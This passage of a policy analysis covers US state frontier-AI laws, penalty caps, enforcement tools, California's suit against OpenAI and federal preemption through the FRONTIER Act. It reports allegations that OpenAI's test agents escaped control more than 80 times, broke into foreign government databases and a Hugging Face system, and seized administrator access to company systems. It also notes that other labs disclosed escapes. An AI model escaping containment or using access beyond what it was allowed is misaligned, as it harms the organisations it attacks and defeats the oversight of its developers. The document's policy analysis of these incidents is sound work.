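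| Rule | Maximum fine | Share of $500 million | Share of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| California; first violation in New York or Illinois | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| Later violations in New York or Illinois | $3 million | 0.6% | 0.015% |
| California's earlier draft | $10 million | 2% | 0.05% |
| New York's original law, later violations | $30 million | 6% | 0.15% |
| EU | $15 million or $600 million | 3% | 3% |

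Legislators deliberately set the caps low. A California Legislature analysis lists the cut from $10 million to $1 million among the amendments to SB 53. New York cut its maximum from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. Davis Wright Tremaine's article describes New York's fines as "starting at" $1 million, but $1 million is the maximum for a first violation.

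Suppose a company with $20 billion in revenue could earn an extra $200 million by skipping a promised safety test and releasing a model a few weeks early. If it had a 50% chance of paying the maximum fine, the expected fine would be $500,000 in California and $300 million in the EU. Only the EU's fine would make skipping the test unprofitable. If the chance fell to 10%, the expected EU fine would be $60 million, and skipping the test would be profitable there too. Audits and whistleblower protection therefore matter as much as the size of the fine, because they make it more likely that someone will discover the violation.

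A court might find several violations in one episode. If the company in this example violated its framework, published a false transparency report and repeated the false claim in an interview, California's maximum penalty would rise to $3 million. But SB 53 does not specify how to count a violation that continues for months. Drafters should count each day or week of a continuing violation as a separate violation.

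The argument for low caps is that the same clause covers both trivial and serious violations. A $600 million fine for leaving a contact address out of a transparency report would be far out of proportion. A legislature could keep a fixed cap for paperwork errors and use a percentage of revenue for knowingly misleading the public or breaking a safety commitment.

### Reputation, court orders and personal liability

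Bad publicity can cost a company more than a fine, depending on who was harmed. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017), John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo studied companies that British financial regulators had punished. When the misconduct had hurt customers or investors, the companies' loss of reputation cost shareholders about nine times as much as the fine. When it had hurt only third parties, the researchers found no such loss. Catastrophic risks from AI fall largely on third parties, so a legislature should not count on the market to punish companies that take them.

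The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, usually cannot fine a company the first time it deceives people, but it can seek penalties from a company that breaks an earlier order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019, about 9% of its 2018 revenue, for violating a 2012 order on privacy.

An order to stop testing until adequate safeguards are in place could delay an AI company's next model while competitors release theirs. The threat of such a delay would probably deter a rich developer more than any fine the state laws allow. SB 53 provides for such orders only in whistleblower cases, though the attorney general can seek them under other laws. The judge would also have to decide which safeguards are adequate, and experts disagree about that.

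The state penalty clauses apply to companies, not their executives. A legislature could require a named senior officer to sign each transparency report and make that officer liable for knowingly false statements. New York's Department of Financial Services already requires the companies it supervises to file a yearly statement on cybersecurity compliance, signed by the chief executive and the head of information security. The department's rulemaking power under the RAISE Act may be broad enough to require something similar from AI developers.

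The evidence for personal liability is mixed. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made chief executives certify their companies' accounts. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found in 2008 that companies then manipulated their accounting estimates less, but relied more on real business decisions, such as cutting research spending, to flatter their results. The act also changed several other rules, so certification may not explain either effect.

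### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026. He served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026) and sued the company on November 16. His announcement of the lawsuit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026), accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public.

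The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the complaint, OpenAI's agents broke into targets including foreign government databases holding health information, and gained administrator access to some of the company's own critical systems. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escape in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The court has not yet ruled on any of these claims.

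An OpenAI spokesperson said that California's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). This does not address the claim that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate, though it may be a fair complaint about the choice of defendant.

The first page of the complaint cites two older laws but not SB 53's penalty clause. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, and public nuisance law covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with public rights. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public suit seeking a penalty under SB 53's clause. SB 53 could still matter, because violating it can count as an unlawful business practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

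California's emergency office said in August that the Hugging Face breach did not have to be reported under SB 53. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, regards the outcome as a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The attorney general could still sue under older laws because they do not depend on SB 53's definition of an incident.

The investigation also suggests that a subpoena may not be enough to get full answers from a company. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded with publicly available information, its blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. If a company withholds documents, the state generally has to ask a court to order the company to release them, which can take months. A legislature could copy the EU and penalise incomplete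 answers directly, with a daily fine that rises with the company's revenue.

Bonta already had a separate agreement with OpenAI from October 2025, when he agreed not to oppose the restructuring of its for-profit arm in return for safety commitments. One commitment lets a safety committee of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation halt the release of a model. Bonta had leverage because California's attorney general supervises charitable assets, so the agreement binds only OpenAI and cannot replace a minimum standard. The power to halt releases would not have prevented the July attack, because the models were still in testing.

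### Investigations in Washington and Brussels

The FTC is also using an older power, its authority over unfair or deceptive practices. In October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The FTC reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. A subpoena does not mean the agency has found a violation.

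The European Commission may be the first of these authorities to use a law written for AI. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026. Both companies have disclosed escapes from testing.

Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests, The Next Web reported in October. The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used only for research or prototyping before release.

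The Commission could reasonably reply that the Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies before a model's release. The duty covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale or use, and including development would mean little if the duty never applied before release. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, though an accidental escape probably would not count as such a test. The Commission's case would be stronger for a new version of a model already on sale in Europe than for an entirely new model. Drafters can avoid this dispute by stating that duties to contain and monitor a model start when training starts.

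### How much the older laws can do

The American cases suggest that governments can act against AI companies under existing law. An older law can even carry a larger penalty than SB 53. California's Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so if a court counted one violation for each customer a company misled, 400 customers would reach SB 53's $1 million cap. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh. The total was that high because the company had distributed so many misleading documents.

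But a consumer-protection case usually needs a deceptive statement or an unfair practice that officials already know about. If a company publishes nothing about its safety testing, officials have little to compare with its conduct. SB 53 requires large developers to make specific public statements, which also makes deception easier to prove under the older consumer-protection laws.

Public nuisance cases can be slow and unpredictable. California local governments sued manufacturers over lead paint in 2000 and settled for $305 million in 2019. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids. OpenAI could argue that its agents harmed particular organisations and not the public as a whole, but the state says future incidents could threaten anything that relies on a computer or an internet connection.

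The older laws also do little to warn officials before an attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it learned of the loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. New legislation is most useful when it adds mandatory monitoring, prompt reports, and a regulator that can get answers before anyone is hurt, all of which the older laws lack. It should also preserve existing remedies, as all three state laws do. If SB 53 had replaced the Unfair Competition Law for frontier developers, the $1 million cap in SB 53 could have protected them from larger penalties.

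### Private rights to sue

New York and Illinois state that their frontier laws create no private right to sue. SB 53 has no such statement, but only the attorney general can seek its civil penalty. A customer who lost money because of a false safety claim might still be able to sue under the Unfair Competition Law, using the SB 53 violation as the unlawful act. The customer could get money back or an order against the company, but not damages. Covered employees can sue over retaliation directly under SB 53, and a court can make the company pay their legal fees if they win.

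Private suits would help where an attorney general has too few staff or is reluctant to confront a powerful local employer. New York City's poor enforcement of its hiring law shows the danger of relying on one agency. But companies could face many suits over minor errors and respond by making their frameworks even vaguer. People injured by a model can already sue for negligence, because the state laws leave existing rights intact, though they would have to prove that the developer was careless and caused the harm.

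A legislature could allow private suits only for the simplest violations. The federal Clean Water Act lets citizens sue a polluter if they first give the government and the polluter 60 days' notice. An AI law could similarly let anyone ask a court to order a company to publish a missing framework or transparency report if the attorney general had not acted within 60 days. The court could not award damages. Such a case would need little evidence, since anyone can check whether a document is on a company's website.

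## Deciding whether national law replaces state law or adds to it

A federal AI law could strengthen state rules or override them, depending on what it still lets states do. For example, Congress might require developers to report a serious incident within 72 hours. If the law sets only a minimum, a state can still demand a report within 24 hours. If it also forbids stricter state rules, 72 hours becomes the deadline everywhere. The table applies both designs to three imaginary states. It also shows the effect of a freeze that stops states from enforcing their own rules and puts nothing in their place.

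| State's own deadline | Federal minimum only | Federal rule that bars stricter ones | Freeze with no federal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours | None |
| 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | None |
| None | 72 hours | 72 hours | None |

The two federal rules help the second and third states equally, because the federal duty raises protection there with or without preemption. Preemption changes the result only in the strict state, where it lowers protection. Preemption therefore needs its own justification, such as lower costs for companies or extra votes for the federal law.

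### What Washington has tried

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. By November, Republican lawmakers were trying again to preempt state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He told the Justice Department to challenge them in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money, and asked his advisers to draft a preemption law. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and this one did not stop states from passing more. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act later that month, and Illinois followed in July 2026. In April 2026, the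 Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado's 2024 law, and Colorado replaced that law in May. Companies had already been attacking it for two years, so it is hard to say how much the federal pressure contributed.

The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would have required large developers to publish frameworks, report incidents within 15 days and hire licensed auditors. In return, it would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, the draft would also have protected employees and contractors who reported violations of federal AI law, with double back pay if the company retaliated.

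Labor unions and consumer advocates objected to the draft, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The House Democrats' commission on AI said it "does not meet the enormity" of the problem, as quoted in McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). On the right, Representative Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

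On July 23 the sponsors introduced a revised version of the draft's frontier rules as the FRONTIER Act. It shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and narrows preemption to outside audits, incident reporting, and disclosure about catastrophic risk. But the preemption no longer expires, and the whistleblower section has been removed. The bill went to two House committees the same day. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), showed no further action, and there appears to have been no vote since.

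News reports in September described bipartisan Senate talks on AI legislation, but the talks do not appear to have produced a public text. In October Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a set of principles. Under these principles, federal experts would write enforceable safety standards, and a developer could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met them (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). These requirements would go well beyond any of the state laws.

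| Measure | Effect on state law | Whistleblower protection | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits and pressure on funding | No | In force, but preempts nothing by itself |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Three-year freeze on laws about developing AI models | Yes, for reports of breaches of federal AI law | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Permanent preemption on three subjects | No | Introduced, not passed |
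| Senate talks, September 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Apparently no public text |
| Cantwell's framework, October 2026 | Not among its six headline principles | Not among its six headline principles | Principles, not a bill |

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then lapses, even if one chamber has passed it, and a member of the new Congress must reintroduce it. The FRONTIER Act would then have to go through committee from the beginning. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act will also lapse unless it becomes law by then, either on its own or as part of another bill.

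### What the FRONTIER Act would change

The table draws on the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill. It is the most detailed federal text available, so it gives the best indication of what replacing the state laws would mean.

| Matter | State frontier laws | FRONTIER Act | Effect of replacing state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights, nobody hurt | No report | Report within 72 hours | Stronger |
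| Loss of control, nobody hurt | Report only if the model's deception meets a strict test | Report within 72 hours | Stronger |
| Order to stop using a model | No such power | Commerce Secretary, if a catastrophe is imminent | Stronger |
| Violation that continues for weeks | Unclear how to count it | Up to $1 million a day | Stronger |
| False statements about catastrophic risk | California bans them anywhere | Bans only knowing ones in transparency reports | Weaker |
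| Developers too small for the federal duties | A state may regulate them | States may not, on the three subjects | Weaker |

The bill's most valuable change is to incident reporting. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack, because the bill treats any loss of control of a frontier model as a reportable incident. Representative Erin Houchin, one of the sponsors, cited an escape from a developer's test environment that week as an incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". But the bill does not define loss of control, and regulators would need to define it to avoid receiving too many reports about trivial escapes.

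The last row of the table looks like a drafting mistake. The federal duties apply only to developers of frontier models, but the preemption clause protects anyone who builds or owns an AI model. If a company trained a dangerous specialised model below the compute threshold, federal law would not require it to disclose the model's catastrophic risks, and states could not require it either. The clause on incident reporting is even broader. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" whether or not they could lead to a catastrophe, so a state might be unable to make a developer report that its model had given patients harmful medical advice. The bill does exempt state laws that protect minors, so California's law on children's chatbots should survive.

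The bill also leaves unclear which existing laws it would displace. It forbids states to adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, but does not define "new". Much of SB 53 would be displaced if the word covers any obligation that goes beyond the federal ones, but the law would remain in force if it covers only obligations created after the bill becomes law. Companies and attorneys general could spend years litigating the definition, so Congress should list the state provisions it intends to replace.

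Laws that apply to every industry would remain in force on either reading, so California could continue its suit against OpenAI under public nuisance law and the Unfair Competition Law. State attorneys general could also enforce the federal duties if they signed up to receive the federal reports. Their cases would have to wait, however, if the US attorney general sued over the same violations.

State whistleblower laws would probably remain in force too, because retaliation is not among the three subjects. A Californian who reported a breach of the FRONTIER Act could rely on the state's general whistleblower statute, which also covers violations of federal law. A colleague in a state with a weaker statute might have no protection. Passing the AI Whistleblower Protection Act alongside the bill would help both of them, because the main disclosure duties would then be part of federal law.

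### The case for a single national rule

Catastrophic risks from AI are national and often international. A model released in San Francisco is available in every state the same day. According to California's complaint, OpenAI's escaped agents reached foreign government databases. The federal government holds the classified intelligence about who might steal a model or use it to build a weapon. It can also spend more on experts. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the June draft would have raised the annual budget of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation from $15 million to $100 million and let it pay specialists more than the normal federal scale allows.

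If federal law sets only a minimum, the strictest large state can also end up setting AI rules for the whole country. A developer cannot easily train separate models for California and Texas, so one state's rule about training affects users in every state, including people who had no vote on it.

Businesses add that conflicting laws are expensive. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal framework must preempt state law because a patchwork is costly and confusing. Small firms have the strongest complaint, since a fixed legal bill takes a larger share of their revenue. Representative Scott Franklin, another sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said it would let smaller innovators build technology instead of "navigating unnecessary federal red tape" (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan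 FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

California's AB 2013 is a better example of that burden than the state frontier laws, which cover only developers of frontier models. AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data and has no size threshold, so it applies to a start-up as well as to Google. The June draft would have preempted it.

### Whether the state laws are a patchwork

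Laws in a patchwork of state laws may contradict each other, so that obeying one breaks another, or they may only differ. California, New York and Illinois share their main definitions and have almost identical rules on frameworks, transparency reports and reportable incidents. Their reporting deadlines, maximum penalties and whistleblower rights differ. New York and Illinois also require disclosure statements and charge fees, and only Illinois requires audits.

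Despite these differences, a developer can comply with all three laws by reporting every incident within 72 hours, commissioning the Illinois audit and filing the two disclosure statements. It has to send similar reports to several offices, but the cost is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The states could remove most of that cost by agreeing on a common form.

The state laws that the FRONTIER Act would preempt may become less alike, because New York's new office can write its own rules and other states may pass laws with different definitions. But state and local laws already vary much more on automated decisions and chatbots, and the Act would leave most of those laws in place. Colorado, for example, gives people a right to human review of some decisions, while New York City requires audits of hiring tools.

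The June draft instead tried to draw a line between developing a model and deploying it, which is hard to do. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that a chatbot law might survive if it regulated how a company offers the service, but not if it forced the company to train or test the model differently. Many laws do both. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* raises the same difficulty, although it describes the draft as a serious attempt at a middle ground.

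### The case for leaving states room

States can try a rule before it applies to the whole country. The federal bill is evidence of this. Between June and July, its reporting deadline fell from 15 days to 72 hours, the deadline New York and Illinois had chosen. Its new section on yearly compliance audits repeats much of the Illinois law, including the limits on note-taking. If Congress had frozen state legislation in July 2025, none of the three frontier laws would have existed for the bill to copy.

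But the states have experimented less than this argument implies. New York dropped several of its own ideas to match California. All three state laws share the same narrow definition of a reportable incident, and Congress came up with a better one.

A stronger reason for caution is that preemption can start before the federal rule works. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, objects that the FRONTIER Act would override state laws immediately, while its market for private safety assessors would "take years to set up". The bill's deadlines support his objection. If it became law on March 1, 2027, the timeline would be roughly as follows.

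| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| March 1, 2027 | Preemption begins |
| By August 28, 2027 | The Commerce Department opens a channel for incident reports and issues rules for frameworks and assessors |
| March 1, 2028 | Large developers must have a framework and hire a compliance auditor |
| A year after the department licenses an assessor with capacity | The largest developers must hire one to judge whether their safeguards are adequate |

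If "new" obligations include existing ones, nobody could enforce California's reporting rule for up to six months before the federal channel opened, or its framework rule for a year. These gaps would be longer if the department missed its deadlines. Congress could avoid them by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty applies, and by letting state law take effect again if the federal agency stops enforcing the federal duty.

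The European Union's AI Act also generally prevents member states from adding their own restrictions on AI systems, though they may give workers more protection. So when the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, member states had limited room to impose their own in the meantime.

The US Clean Air Act, which Trahan's office cites as a model for sharing enforcement with states, contains a compromise between replacing state law and adding to it. The Act generally lets states set stricter limits on factories and power plants, but for new cars it allows only two sets of standards: the federal one and, with federal permission, California's, which other states may copy. An AI law modeled on the car rules would spare developers 50 different sets of rules and still let one state go further. It would suit frontier AI fairly well, since most of the leading American developers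 are in California, but unlike a plain federal minimum, it would depend on a federal agency being willing to grant permission.

### Keeping the rules current

The rules will become outdated quickly, whether a state or the national government writes them. The FRONTIER Act requires the Commerce Department to review its rules for safety frameworks at least once a year and the coverage thresholds every two years. California does less, because its officials can only recommend changes to the definitions.

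However, the department could only raise the thresholds. The bill directs it to consider advances in algorithms, but these are a reason to lower the compute threshold, because they let developers build equally capable models with less computing power. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, then after three years a developer could match today's 10^26-operation model with 1.25 × 10^25 operations. That developer would owe no federal duties, and states could not impose their own. A statute that preempts state law should let the regulator lower thresholds as well as raise them.

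An expiry date on the clause that overrides state law is another way to force a review. Trahan's office said the three-year limit in the June draft would make Congress return to the subject. If Congress did nothing, states would regain their power to regulate, so companies that wanted a national rule would have a reason to help renew it, whereas a permanent clause would give them a reason to block changes they dislike.

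Governments can also reduce duplication without preemption by accepting compliance with each other's rules. SB 53 lets California's emergency office designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer can then choose to follow the federal rule instead of the state's. Breaking the federal rule then counts as a violation of California law, so the state can still go to court if federal officials don't act.

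California's procedure does not cover EU rules, but a legislature could add them for safety frameworks, since OpenAI already publishes one text for both. Incident reports would need more care, because some of the EU Code's deadlines are longer than those in New York and Illinois. A state could accept the European report instead of its own form if the developer sent the state a copy by the state's deadline.
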